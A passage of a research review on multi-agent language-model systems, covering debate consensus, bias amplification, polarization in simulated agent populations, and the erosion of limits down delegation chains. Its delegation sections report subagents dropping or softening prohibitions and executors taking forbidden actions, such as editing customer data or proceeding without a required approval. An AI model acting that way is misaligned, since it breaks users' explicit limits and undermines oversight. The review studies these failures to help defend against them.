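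The measure overlaps heavily with unanimity. Instances that give the same answer to every question must also be right or wrong together, so a debate that ends in agreement will almost always produce a score near 1, even if it corrected all but one of the wrong answers. The score does show how little the second and third votes add once the instances have read one another's responses. Someone who wants to use several copies as a check should therefore record each copy's answers before the copies talk.

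### Whether a hostile debate moves positions

Questions with a correct answer may encourage agreement, because a good argument can settle them. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) instead used 50 survey questions on political and social issues, which have no correct answer. Each instance in a group of two or three chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph defending it. The instances then replied to one another for four or five turns. At each turn, the replying instance received an instruction to seek common ground (friendly), an instruction to stress-test the positions and avoid easy agreement (hostile), or an instruction that set no tone.

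The tone of the instructions had a large effect on what the instances wrote. When two instances of GPT-5.6 Terra debated, they reported strong agreement in 92% of replies under friendly instructions, 87% under neutral ones and 17% under hostile ones. Most replies under hostile instructions still reported qualified agreement. Under the same hostile instructions, groups of different models reported qualified disagreement in 44% of replies, compared with 12% for the copies. A separate model that read only the text mostly agreed with these labels, so the replies differed in their writing as well as their labels.

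Instances almost always kept their original option. They still held it by their last turn in 92–97% of comparisons, depending on the type of group. Qian also secretly instructed some instances to oppose whatever their partner had just written. The partners became much more argumentative, but only 7.7% changed their option, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with the near-universal unanimity in the other experiment, because the unanimity figures cover only questions on which the instances started out divided. Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra mostly agreed from the beginning, so they had little reason to change. Qian suggests that the members of a group need different information or tools to change one another's minds, since instances with the same prompt and knowledge seldom have anything new to offer.

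A model can also keep its chosen option while losing confidence in its argument for it. Qian could read the probabilities behind the answers of two of the models. One of them, Qwen3.8 27B, rated its own earlier paragraph 6.76 out of 7 after neutral filler text but 5.54 after a forced attack. The average probability of the option it would choose was 46% before it answered and 93% once its answer was in the context, and later arguments made little difference to this probability.

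The copies therefore used polarized language in these debates without adopting polarized positions. Survey answers could still miss smaller shifts, because an option such as "completely disagree" covers a range of views and is already the most extreme choice available.

### How a weak bias becomes a unanimous one

Majorities tend to win debates, and copies of a language model have the same leanings, so a slight preference in one instance could decide the group's outcome. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses a model from the physics of magnets to explain when this should happen. In a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors, while heat flips spins at random.

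In the debate version, each instance chooses between two options, which count as +1 and −1. Two influences act on the choice. One is conformity, which is λ times the sum of the choices that the instance sees, and the other is its own bias, b. Add these to get the total push F. The instance then picks +1 with a probability proportional to exp(F/T) and −1 with a probability proportional to exp(−F/T), where T is the sampling temperature. The average of many such choices is

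(exp(F/T) − exp(−F/T))/(exp(F/T) + exp(−F/T)) = tanh(F/T).

The function tanh has an S-shaped graph that runs from −1 to 1. It is almost equal to its input when the input is near 0, and it flattens out at both ends.

Let m(t) be the group's average choice in round t. If each instance sees z others, the sum of their choices is roughly z·m(t), which gives

m(t+1) = tanh[(λz·m(t) + b)/T].

When m is small, each round multiplies it by about λz/T. This ratio corresponds to s in the straight-line rule, and the threshold is again 1. If the ratio is below 1, an accidental imbalance fades and the group stays close to its members' own bias. If it is above 1, any imbalance grows until the curve flattens.

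With T = 1 and b = 0.05, an instance with no peers would choose the favored option 52.5% of the time. In a group with λz = 0.5, the figure settles at 55%. In a group with λz = 1.5, it rises to 94%, and most of the rise takes about eight rounds. But if fewer than about 45% of the second group's members initially choose the favored option, conformity outweighs the bias and the group settles with a majority for the other option.

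Real debates involve only a handful of instances, so chance variation makes the threshold less sharp. Okawa expected and found a gradual crossover rather than a sudden jump. In one experiment, six or more instances chose between two meaningless symbols or matched job duties to a man's or a woman's name, at varying temperatures and bias strengths. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led to nearly unanimous choices within a few rounds.

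However, low temperature alone would produce some of this. At T = 0.1, an instance with b = 0.05 and no peers would choose the favored option 73% of the time. When Okawa estimated λ from the debates, it was positive for the Llama and DeepSeek models but negative for the GPT-4.1 models. A negative λ means that instances are less likely to choose an option when their peers favor it, so conformity can't explain a biased consensus among copies of GPT-4.1.

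Mixing models smooths the jump because the group's response averages several different S-curves, which makes it less steep than a single one. Suppose λz/T is 1.2, just enough for a small imbalance to grow in a group with no bias. If half the instances instead have a bias of 0.5 toward one option and the other half have the same bias toward the other, with T still at 1, the slope of each instance's curve near an even split is 0.79 of its maximum. The group then multiplies an imbalance by 1.2 × 0.79, or about 0.94, so the imbalance shrinks and the group can remain divided.

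Okawa tested this with groups of three and found that mixing different models reduced the effect of an artificial bias but did not remove it. As the researchers varied this bias, the average choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of copies and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek.

A value of m near 1 means that every instance chose the same option, but that option need not be extreme. For example, three instances that all pick the letter O over the letter I are unanimous and biased, but choosing O is not an extreme position.

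### When the group agrees on a wrong answer

Agreement does more harm because debate does not reliably correct errors first. In the debates between small models, accuracy rose by about one percentage point over a simple vote on the initial answers in Qwen and Gemma. It rose by half a point in Llama, but that gain is uncertain. Hao and colleagues found that a round of debate and a round of solitary reconsideration produced the same majority-vote accuracy, 77.35%, though debate used 57% more tokens. Instances that followed their peers corrected some errors and introduced others.

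The share of unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after solitary reconsideration. Majority accuracy did not fall, but the groups' mistakes became harder to notice because there was no longer a dissenting answer that might have prompted a second look.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, ask when a correct minority can win. In their model, an instance that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, its dissent can lead others to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which such reconsideration produces correct answers. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the correct minority by

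Λ = 1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ.

The minority grows if Λ is greater than 1, which requires c to be below

c* = γ/(γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical withholding rate is about 55%. If instances withhold 40% of their dissent, the minority grows by 16% per round. If they withhold 70%, the minority shrinks by 17% per round and the error becomes permanent.

To estimate these rates, the researchers gave nine models problems whose clues they had divided among the instances. After each round, they asked each instance for its answer again in a separate query, promising that nobody else would see it. Discussion helped less the further withholding rose above the critical rate. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. In a follow-up, forcing every dissenting instance to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion.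 Forcing them all to state their own answers helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched.

Models that reason before answering withheld less disagreement, but their private answers followed the majority more often, and they tended to share only the evidence that supported their own answer. Discussion helped more when reasoning was turned off. However, the instances exchanged short structured messages instead of arguing freely, and the pattern was unclear on one of the three outside benchmarks. A private answer is also an output, so it may not reveal anything the model withheld.

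### Whether positions move outward

Psychologists call it group polarization when a group moves, after discussion, further in the direction its members already leaned. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested for it directly in a simulation based on a classic experiment with human groups. They gave four instances of one model initial ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. The instances discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave a new rating.

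The instances' average rating started at 1.5 and fell by a mean of 0.09 over 24 discussions. It should have risen toward 3 if discussion polarized them. The change had a standard deviation of 0.56 between discussions, so an average rise of more than about 0.15 points is unlikely. In 21 discussions, the final average was between 1 and 2, which looks like compromise. The researchers also tried four instructions that should have encouraged polarization, such as telling the instances to care about the question or to say what they really thought, but none reliably did. One made the discussions two and a half times as long but left the ratings near the middle.

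The setup favored compromise because the instances had to reach agreement. The initial ratings were also assigned, so they may not have matched the model's own leanings, which amplification is supposed to act on. But debates that did not require agreement have not produced clear escalation either. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, positions mostly moved toward neutral. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama instances reached very similar final positions without being told to agree, and longer debates made those positions more similar, but similarity does not show which way they moved.

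The best candidate for escalation is a task in which ten instances of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments to one another. Okawa measured the share of American stocks in each portfolio, which can rise gradually. At low temperatures, an initial lean toward the United States became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. Attributing this change to debate would require knowing how far the portfolios would have moved if each instance had revised its own proposal alone.

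A test of real escalation would start from the model's own views. Researchers could ask many separate instances to rate policy proposals from 0 to 100, then select proposals whose ratings lean to one side but leave plenty of room to become more extreme, say around 65. Groups of copies would then debate these proposals for a dozen rounds, with no requirement to agree, and privately rate them after each round. For comparison, other instances would reconsider the proposals alone for just as long.

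A higher average rating would not be enough to show escalation. If ratings of 60, 65 and 75 all become 75, the average rises by more than 8 points, but no instance holds a more extreme view than the most extreme one did at the start. If they all become 90, every instance is more extreme than any was at the start. The researchers should also reverse the wording of each proposal. An instance that gave "ban private cars from city centers" a 65 should give "allow private cars in city centers" about 35, and escalation should lower that second rating. If both ratings rise, the instances are only becoming more willing to agree with any proposal they are given.

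## Whether simulated societies of agents polarize

In the usual debate procedure, every instance reads every other instance's answer. In a larger population, an agent hears from only some of the others, and if those mostly share its views, it is in an echo chamber. Echo chambers can push people toward extremes. Simulated populations of language models more often converge on a single answer than polarize, with a few exceptions. Many of the simulations have design flaws that make their results hard to interpret.

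### Group polarization in people

In a 1969 experiment on group polarization, the psychologists Moscovici and Zavalloni had people rate their opinions individually, discuss them as a group until they agreed, and then rate them again. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a later example, a "Deliberation Day" in Colorado studied by Sunstein and colleagues. After discussing three political issues, liberals moved left and conservatives moved right. However, some structured discussions make like-minded groups less polarized.

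Psychologists usually give two explanations for group polarization. According to the first, members of a group that leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side, including some that are new to them. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a proposal and one against, with no overlap between them. If a person's opinion is the number of arguments they know for the proposal minus the number against, each starts at +1. Once they have shared everything, each knows six arguments for and three against, so they are all at +3.

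Copies of one model have fewer new arguments to offer each other. If three instances all start with the same two arguments for the proposal and the same one against, they are still at +1 after the discussion, with one more argument for than against. Random sampling gives copies some different arguments, but perhaps not many. In one simulation with a small Mistral model, only about 22% of the statements agents wrote to persuade each other were unique when the population started out divided.

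The other explanation is social comparison. People like to hold the view their group admires at least as strongly as the other members do, so they move further toward it when they learn that the others lean the same way. An instance has no reputation to protect, but it could imitate this behavior from human writing. So far, instances in groups have tended more to agree with one another than to outdo one another.

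The simulated discussions in which Liu and colleagues found no polarization offer a rough test of the first explanation. In some of them, the researchers told each instance that it found it easier to agree with arguments it had not heard before. This raised the final ratings by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. Only one of the five instructions had a clear effect in the predicted direction. Telling each instance that it would rather not hold the group up lowered the ratings by 0.23 points.

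In simulation research, "polarization" often means that a population is divided into two opposing camps, which differs from group polarization. A population that starts in two camps and stays there is polarized in this sense even if nobody's opinion has become more extreme.

### An echo chamber of 100 agents

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) gives the clearest report of polarization. A hundred instances of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 discussed whether AI should have human rights, or whether students with a master's degree should pursue a doctorate or get a job. Each agent had one of five stances, from one extreme (−2) to the other (2), and a short reason for it. The five stances were equally common at the start. On each of ten turns, every agent read the stances and reasons of five others and then stated its own again.

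Ohagi varied the strength of the echo chamber. These were the average results in English over three trials, except where trials differed widely:

| Topic and model | Weak echo chamber | Strong echo chamber |
|---|---|---|
| AI rights, GPT-3.5 | All "better not to give" | 69 "better not to give," 31 "better to give" |
| AI rights, GPT-4 | 99 "absolutely must not give" | 55 "absolutely must not give," 45 "absolutely must give" |
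| Doctorate, GPT-3.5 | Nearly all for a doctorate, moderately in two trials and absolutely in one | 85 absolutely for a doctorate, 11 moderately for a job |
| Doctorate, GPT-4 | 50 absolutely for a job, 40 absolutely for a doctorate | 43 absolutely for each |

Populations of GPT-4 agents mostly ended at the extremes, in either one camp or two. But in Japanese-language discussions of doctorates, all 100 agents ended up neutral with both models and both echo-chamber strengths.

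The way Ohagi paired the agents explains part of the split. An agent with a positive stance sᵢ met an agent with stance sⱼ with a probability that depended on

1/(1 + exp(−α(sⱼ − sᵢ))),

where α is the strength of the echo chamber, 0.5 or 1. The rule was a mirror image for negative stances. It therefore favored partners who were more extreme on the same side, and not simply partners with similar views. With α at 1 and equal numbers at each stance, an agent at 1 was about one and a half times as likely to hear from an agent at 2 as from another at 1, and six times as likely as from an agent at −1. The stances it heard averaged about 1.05. Even an agent that just averaged its own view with the views it heard would have stayed on its own side, so two camps could persist without any tendency in the model to become more extreme.

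The pairing rule doesn't fully explain the results. Under the same rule, GPT-3.5 agents mostly settled on moderate stances on AI rights, while GPT-4 agents moved to the ends of the scale. The GPT-4 agents' near-unanimous opposition to AI rights occurred in the weaker echo chamber, and Ohagi reports similar results with α at 0.1 or −0.1, when pairing was almost random.

In another run with GPT-4, 60 of the 100 agents started out thinking it "better to give" AI rights, and ten held each of the other stances. With α at 0.5, all 100 ended at "absolutely must give." The opinions the 60 agents heard at first averaged about 0.8 points from neutral in favor of rights, slightly milder than their own. Averaging would therefore not have moved them to the extreme, so this looks like real group polarization.

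The agents' reasons seem to have helped the population unite, and perhaps also to reach an extreme. Agents tended to merge one another's reasons, and one agent's case against AI rights came to combine social disruption, lost jobs, ethics, privacy and AI's lack of emotion. This resembles people pooling one-sided arguments. When Ohagi removed the reasons from the weak echo chamber, two of three trials split into camps and the third settled on the moderate "better not to give."

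The agents' tone became milder as their positions became more extreme. Ohagi had given the most extreme stances emotional reasons full of exclamation marks, but the agents replaced them with polite ones after a single turn. Someone who monitored only the tone would have missed the shift in positions.

These models date from 2023, and only one step separated a moderate stance from an extreme one. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) tested networks with five levels of homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. Mixed networks tended to converge, while networks of like-minded agents could preserve distinct opinions. The results also depended heavily on which of two models the researchers used.

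That experiment could not fully test whether an echo chamber makes its members more extreme, because two agents with the same opinion never changed it when they talked. If everyone in a group was at 5 on the 0-to-6 scale, nobody could reach 6 by talking to the others. The experiment shows that separation can keep opinions apart, but not that it drives them further apart.

### Populations that converge

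The best-known evidence of convergence comes from *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* by Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023). They gave ten instances of GPT-3.5 different personas and initial opinions on 15 topics with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a hoax. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported its own opinion, which a classifier scored from −2 to 2.

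When the tweets were about a false claim, the average opinion fell from 0 to −1.33. When they were about a true claim, it rose to 0.52. The standard deviation of opinions fell from 1.49 to between 0.60 and 0.66. Even when all ten agents began by strongly believing that global warming was a hoax, they ended up rejecting the idea, with an average opinion of −1.3.

Conversation may not have caused much of this. In a control condition, the agents kept their personas but reported their opinions repeatedly without reading any tweets, and their opinions still moved toward the truth. An agent that plays a climate skeptic is working against what the model learned in training, and the role may weaken with every answer.

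The agents stayed divided only when Chuang and colleagues told them to show confirmation bias. The strongest instruction told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and "completely dismiss" the rest. With this instruction, the final spread of opinions was between 1.24 and 1.65, depending on the claim's wording and the agents' type of memory. The spread had started at 1.49, so the instruction mostly prevented convergence and did little to push the agents apart.

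In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss a question with no known answer, so that scientific fact would not sway their opinions. They used the Ship of Theseus puzzle, which is about whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. The agents were instances of either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. In each exchange, one agent argued for its view, and the other could accept the argument and move one step closer to that view, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it.

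The populations converged on agreement with whatever statement the researchers presented, whether they started evenly spread over the scale or divided between its two ends. They agreed that the ship was the same when given that statement and that it was different when given the opposite one, so their agreement did not reflect a shared view about ships.

The published version of this research, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), argues that the agents did not simply give in to each other, because they accepted an argument more readily the more it supported the statement. This describes the Mistral agents well, but Llama agents in the evenly spread population accepted nearly any argument, including ones that strongly opposed the statement.

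When 101 of the 140 agents started at "strongly disagree" and the rest disagreed less strongly, Mistral populations still moved toward agreement, but Llama populations never did. Llama agents who discussed whether the ship was the same became milder, and most settled on plain disagreement. Those who discussed whether it was different became more extreme, as "strongly disagree" displaced the other opinions.

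*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects* (2025) names the two main forces in these results. Topic bias pulls agents toward the opinion on a subject that the model absorbed from its training data, and agreement bias makes them agree. Chuang and colleagues' agents mainly showed topic bias, since they rejected false claims, while the ship discussions mainly showed agreement bias. Other tendencies matter in particular settings. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025), models choosing between full, partial and no funding for an item sought consensus but were also cautious about spending and influenced by ethical concerns.

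### Telling amplification from a hidden preference

Topic bias can imitate group polarization. In a standard theory of opinion change, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its initial opinion and what it hears:

x(t+1) = (1 − λ)·x(0) + λ·(average opinion heard).

If agents only average their opinions, a group that starts between 55 and 65 on a 100-point scale should stay in that range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, the probability that agents gave to the correct answer moved outside the group's initial range. These agents behaved as if they had a hidden anchor, an opinion they kept returning to that differed from the one they first expressed.

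Suppose a group of copies starts at an average of 60, with a shared anchor of 90 and a λ of 0.8. The average rises to 66 after one round and to about 87 after ten. The group has become more extreme in the direction it already leaned, although no instance has exaggerated anything it heard. This illustrates the third view of drift, in which training sets the resting point.

Starting the same copies on the other side of the issue would separate the two explanations. A group that starts at 40 should move toward 90 if it has an anchor there, but toward 0 if discussion amplifies whatever lean the group has. The climate discussions support an anchor, because agents who all began by calling global warming a hoax reversed their position. When all ten began by strongly denying that it was real, their average still moved toward the truth, but only from −2 to −1.2.

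Ohagi's AI rights discussions fit amplification better. Agents running the same GPT-4 model ended at "absolutely must not give" when their opinions started out balanced, and at "absolutely must give" when they started out leaning that way. In the Llama discussions about the ship, the endpoint also depended on where the agents began. A population's initial lean may decide the outcome only when the model has a weak opinion on the topic. If so, topics with a known answer would make polarization look rarer than it is, because they give the model a strong anchor.

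### When the prompt contains the expected result

*The PIMMUR Principles* makes a broader criticism of these simulations. Its name comes from six requirements for a simulation that claims to reproduce human social behavior. The researchers checked 576 studies from 350 papers against them, leaving out cases where the papers gave too little information:

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
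|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have varied backgrounds or characters | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not steer agents toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
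| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria. To test awareness, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was about. The models answered correctly 65.2% of the time. A model that recognizes a famous experiment may produce the textbook result, and the paper lists the Ship of Theseus study among those with an easily recognized design. The judgments about steering are less certain, because the six models used to decide which instructions steered the agents agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

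The researchers then repeated five published experiments, changing them to meet the principles. One was a simulation of how fake news spreads among 30 instances of GPT-3.5. The original prompt said that people often show confirmation bias and that the agent "should demonstrate a similar tendency." At the end, 56% of the agents believed the fake news with that instruction and 33% without it, so the instruction accounted for much of the result.

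Messages in the 15-agent telephone game lost their meaning faster when agents weren't told to be accurate, and the results showed no statistically significant difference from those of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. The original instruction to be accurate isn't necessarily a flaw when studying working agents, which are often told the same thing, but relays that include it don't show how a message changes when nobody asks for accuracy.

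Another experiment tested the theory that relationships among three people tend toward patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend." When the prompt listed who liked whom, 61% of the groups ended in a pattern the theory predicts, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, only 34% of the groups did. An agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other typically remarked on the conflict and stayed friends with both.

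Agents also followed the majority less when they learned its opinion through discussion rather than from a line such as "ten others chose B." The fifth result, that a few agents in a growing social network collect a disproportionate share of the connections, held even when newcomers could no longer see how many friends each agent had. These replications used older models, mainly GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, and some changed several things at once. They show that prompts can create social behavior, but not that all such behavior comes from prompts.

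The paper excludes studies concerned only with how groups of machines behave. Such studies don't need human data, and in research on copies of one model, giving the agents varied characters would remove the similarity being studied. Steering and awareness still matter, because a developer wants to know what agents will do without a researcher's hints. Chuang and colleagues produced divisions by instructing agents to show confirmation bias, so their results show mainly that the agents followed instructions. Ohagi did not instruct the GPT-4 agents to become more extreme, so those results are harder to dismiss.

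Even with neutral prompts, researchers need to check whether a change begins before agents can influence each other. Liu and colleagues simulated 16 agents who sat at four tables, contributed credits to a shared project and changed tables after each of five rounds. An instruction saying that agents tend to do what those around them are doing raised contributions by 1.76 credits on average. First-round contributions were already higher with the instruction, at 7.3 credits compared with 5.7 without it. No agent had yet seen what anyone else gave, so this early difference could not have come from generosity spreading from table to table.

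## Whether pressure grows and limits weaken down a chain of delegation

A distorted work order can change what an agent does to someone's files, whereas polarization in a simulated society changes only what the agents say. An orchestrator might pass on a goal with slightly more urgency and slightly weaker restrictions, and each subagent further down might do the same, until the last instance has a pressing task and no prohibitions. Experiments show that limits can weaken this way, though how much depends on the model and on how it writes the handoff. There is very little evidence that urgency grows.

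### What a subagent receives

An orchestrator has the user's whole conversation in its context, including corrections, reasons and remarks the user made only once. A subagent normally starts with just the orchestrator's brief, so it can't tell what the orchestrator left out. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which the orchestrator also chooses the subagent's role, files and model, and any background notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false.

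Under one set of orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), subagents inherit their parent's tools and workspace permissions by default, but every prompt to them has to be self-contained. A subagent can therefore get permission to edit a database automatically, but it learns that the user ruled out such edits only if the orchestrator includes this in the prompt.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a brief state the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It also describes an alternative, a fork, which is a subagent that inherits the parent's full context. A fork therefore has every limit in its context, but it lacks the fresh, short context that is one of the main reasons to delegate.

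Chains of delegation are usually short. In Claude Code, subagents can start further subagents only three layers deep. But a single task can involve many subagents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that Claude Code created an average of about 134 per task on the hard tasks of one benchmark.

### One instruction over three hops

Suppose a user writes, "Fix the checkout page by Friday, but do not touch the customer data." Earlier in the conversation, the user explained that a previous repair had wiped hundreds of addresses.

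In the first handoff, the orchestrator writes to a subagent, "Fix the checkout page by Thursday, so there is time to test it. Avoid changing customer data." This message omits the reason for the prohibition and weakens "do not" to "avoid." The subagent discovers that checkout fails when an address contains odd characters. It hands the repair to a second subagent with the brief, "Checkout fails on badly formatted addresses. Urgent, needed by Wednesday. Be careful with customer records." The second subagent passes the last piece of work to a third with the brief, "URGENT: correct the badly formatted addresses in the database today."

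The third subagent has inherited permission to edit the database, and by following its brief exactly, it does what the user ruled out.

Every instance has to pass on the goal for its brief to make sense, but it can leave out the prohibitions and the brief will still read well. A prohibition can also look irrelevant to a subtask. An orchestrator that wants to know why a page is failing may see no reason to mention a prohibition concerning customer data, even though the cause could turn out to be in that data. The deadline in this example tightened because each instance left itself time to check the work.

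### How a requirement becomes a remark

In the example, the prohibition weakened before it disappeared. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of weakening in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. They wrote synthetic office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company, each missing an approval. Before giving any model a task, they fixed which actions were off limits, what approval was missing, who could grant it and what the agent could safely do instead.

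Each run had three stages. First, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified the missing approval in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. A model then wrote a handoff note. Finally, in a separate call, an executor chose an action from a list. It had the note and the task's goal in its context, but not the company's full policy. Nobody granted the approval at any stage, so the action that required it stayed off limits.

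In one example, the task was to share a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. The handoff note still mentioned the missing security approval, but described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. Someone checking only whether the note mentioned the missing approval would have found nothing wrong.

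The researchers varied how the model wrote the note. They counted a note as weakened if it reduced the condition to a caveat, postponed it, left it out, or lacked a detail the next agent needed, such as the safe alternative.

| How the model wrote the note | Weakened notes | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the condition in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
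| Summarized over several simulated hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted the condition into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarized, but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Summarizing weakened the most notes, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. Summaries often left out details such as who could give the approval, but losing those details doesn't necessarily make an executor go ahead. A note that leaves the approval for someone else to handle can look like permission to proceed.

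These rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary handoffs, because most of the conditions pushed the note-writer to weaken the note in a particular way. The executor's instructions also told it to trust the note and not to treat caveats as reasons to stop. The forbidden actions therefore show how much harm a weakened note can do when the next agent trusts it.

The model made a large difference too. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini wrote weakened notes in 22.7% of runs, and none of its runs ended in a forbidden action. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning turned on wrote weakened notes in 64.8% of runs, and 58.3% of its runs ended in a forbidden action. With reasoning turned off, it wrote weakened notes slightly more often (70.4%), but fewer runs ended in a forbidden action (43.1%).

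### Stopping the action without repairing the note

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, nearly all of them weakened, and ran each through two executor setups. With no other change, the executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Telling them to check for a visible authorization first reduced the rate to 1.6%, and a stricter instruction reduced it to zero.

The notes had not changed, and 95.3% of them still gave a weakened version of the rule. The system would have passed as safe on a test that scored only the final action. But another agent might later read the same note, perhaps from a shared memory, without the instruction to check, and it would then start from the weakened rule.

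Repairing the notes also worked, and it left a reliable record for later agents. When the researchers restored all the missing facts, the share of executors that recognized the condition as a reason to stop rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell to zero. In a related test, adding only the statement that the action was blocked cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the fact that an approval was missing left them at 73.4%. The executors had been instructed to obey explicit blocks, which partly explains the difference. The result still suggests that people or agents writing a brief should write "do not change the customer data" and not just mention that changes need approval.

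### Losses that nobody encouraged

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs with and without an attacker. In the runs without one, an orchestrator read a business request containing two mandatory requirements, some preferences and irrelevant background. It wrote a handoff for two workers, which proposed settings, and for a merger, which combined their proposals into a decision. The researchers designed the tasks so that if the merger had lost a key requirement, the decision that best satisfied the preferences would violate it.

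With Qwen3 8B, the final decision broke a requirement in 62.5% of tasks when the orchestrator wrote free text and in 56.2% when it wrote JSON. With JSON, the rate was much lower for the other models, at 8.3% for Gemma 4 12B, 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b, and zero in 12 tasks for GPT-5.6 Luna. A competent model can therefore pass on a few clear requirements with almost no loss. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Flash preserved nearly every fact when it only had to reissue a brief.

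The researchers also added a hop for Qwen3 8B, in which another instance shortened the handoff to at most 120 words. Violations rose from 30 to 36 of the 48 tasks when the handoff was free text, but stayed at 27 when it was JSON. This comparison directly measures the effect of one more hop, though a difference of six tasks could be partly chance.

The handoff didn't cause every violation. In another condition, Qwen3 8B received a complete and correct list of the requirements, and a program checked the decision against the list and allowed one repair. The system still failed to produce an acceptable decision in 39.6% of tasks, so much of the trouble was that the model couldn't apply the requirements even when it had all of them.

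Handoffs can also make limits stricter. When Qwen3 8B had to list the mandatory requirements, it rarely left one out. Its most common error was to list a preference as mandatory. A subagent that received such a list would face more restrictions than the user had set and might refuse work the user wanted.

Harder settings can produce much larger losses. Chen and colleagues cite a finance benchmark by Li and Wang. On it, the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when an orchestrator delegated the job to subagents. That experiment used a model with 32 billion parameters, and stronger models might lose less.

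An orchestrator can also distort a task by adding to it. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up facts on the web, either directly or through subagents running on the same model. In one case, the user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked its subagent about a Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, so the user would have received the wrong year. GPT-5 often specified whether a title was a book, a film or something else. When it delegated questions about books too recent for its training data, only 4–6% of these additions were correct.

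### Whether the losses compound

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple formula for how losses add up. If each hop preserves the user's intent with probability 1 − e, the share lost after k hops is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

With e at 0.03, a chain loses 14.1% over five hops and 26.3% over ten. The 3% is an illustration, not a measurement.

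The 14.1% can be read as the probability that a single prohibition has disappeared after five hops. If a task comes with ten prohibitions and each disappears independently with that probability, the chance that at least one is gone after five hops is about 78%.

The formula guarantees that long chains end badly. Let L(t) be the share lost after t hops. Each hop then loses a fraction e of whatever is left:

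L(t+1) = e + (1 − e)·L(t).

This is the straight-line rule x(t+1) = a + s·x(t), with a = e and s = 1 − e. Its resting point is e/e = 1, so any loss rate above zero eventually leads to total loss. This assumes that every hop loses the same share, that the losses are independent, and that no later instance repairs them.

The relay experiments cast doubt on equal losses at each hop, because much of the loss of facts and certainty came in the early hops. Sun and colleagues' summaries seem to show the opposite pattern. One simulated hop weakened 25% of the notes, so the formula predicts about 44% after two, but the actual figure was 100%. However, the researchers changed the notes' format and wording as well as the number of hops, and a model wrote all the stages of each chain in a single response, so the extra hop may have had little to do with the jump.

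The assumption of independence is especially doubtful when every instance runs on the same model. Suppose that a model reliably passes on 70% of the limits it receives but has a 10% chance per hop of dropping each of the remaining 30%. The average loss at the first hop is still 3%. After five hops the chain has lost 12.3%, close to the formula's figure. After a hundred hops it has lost 30%, compared with the formula's 95%. Losses level off in this case because the instances share the same habits, but for the same reason, adding more copies won't preserve the limits that the model tends to drop.

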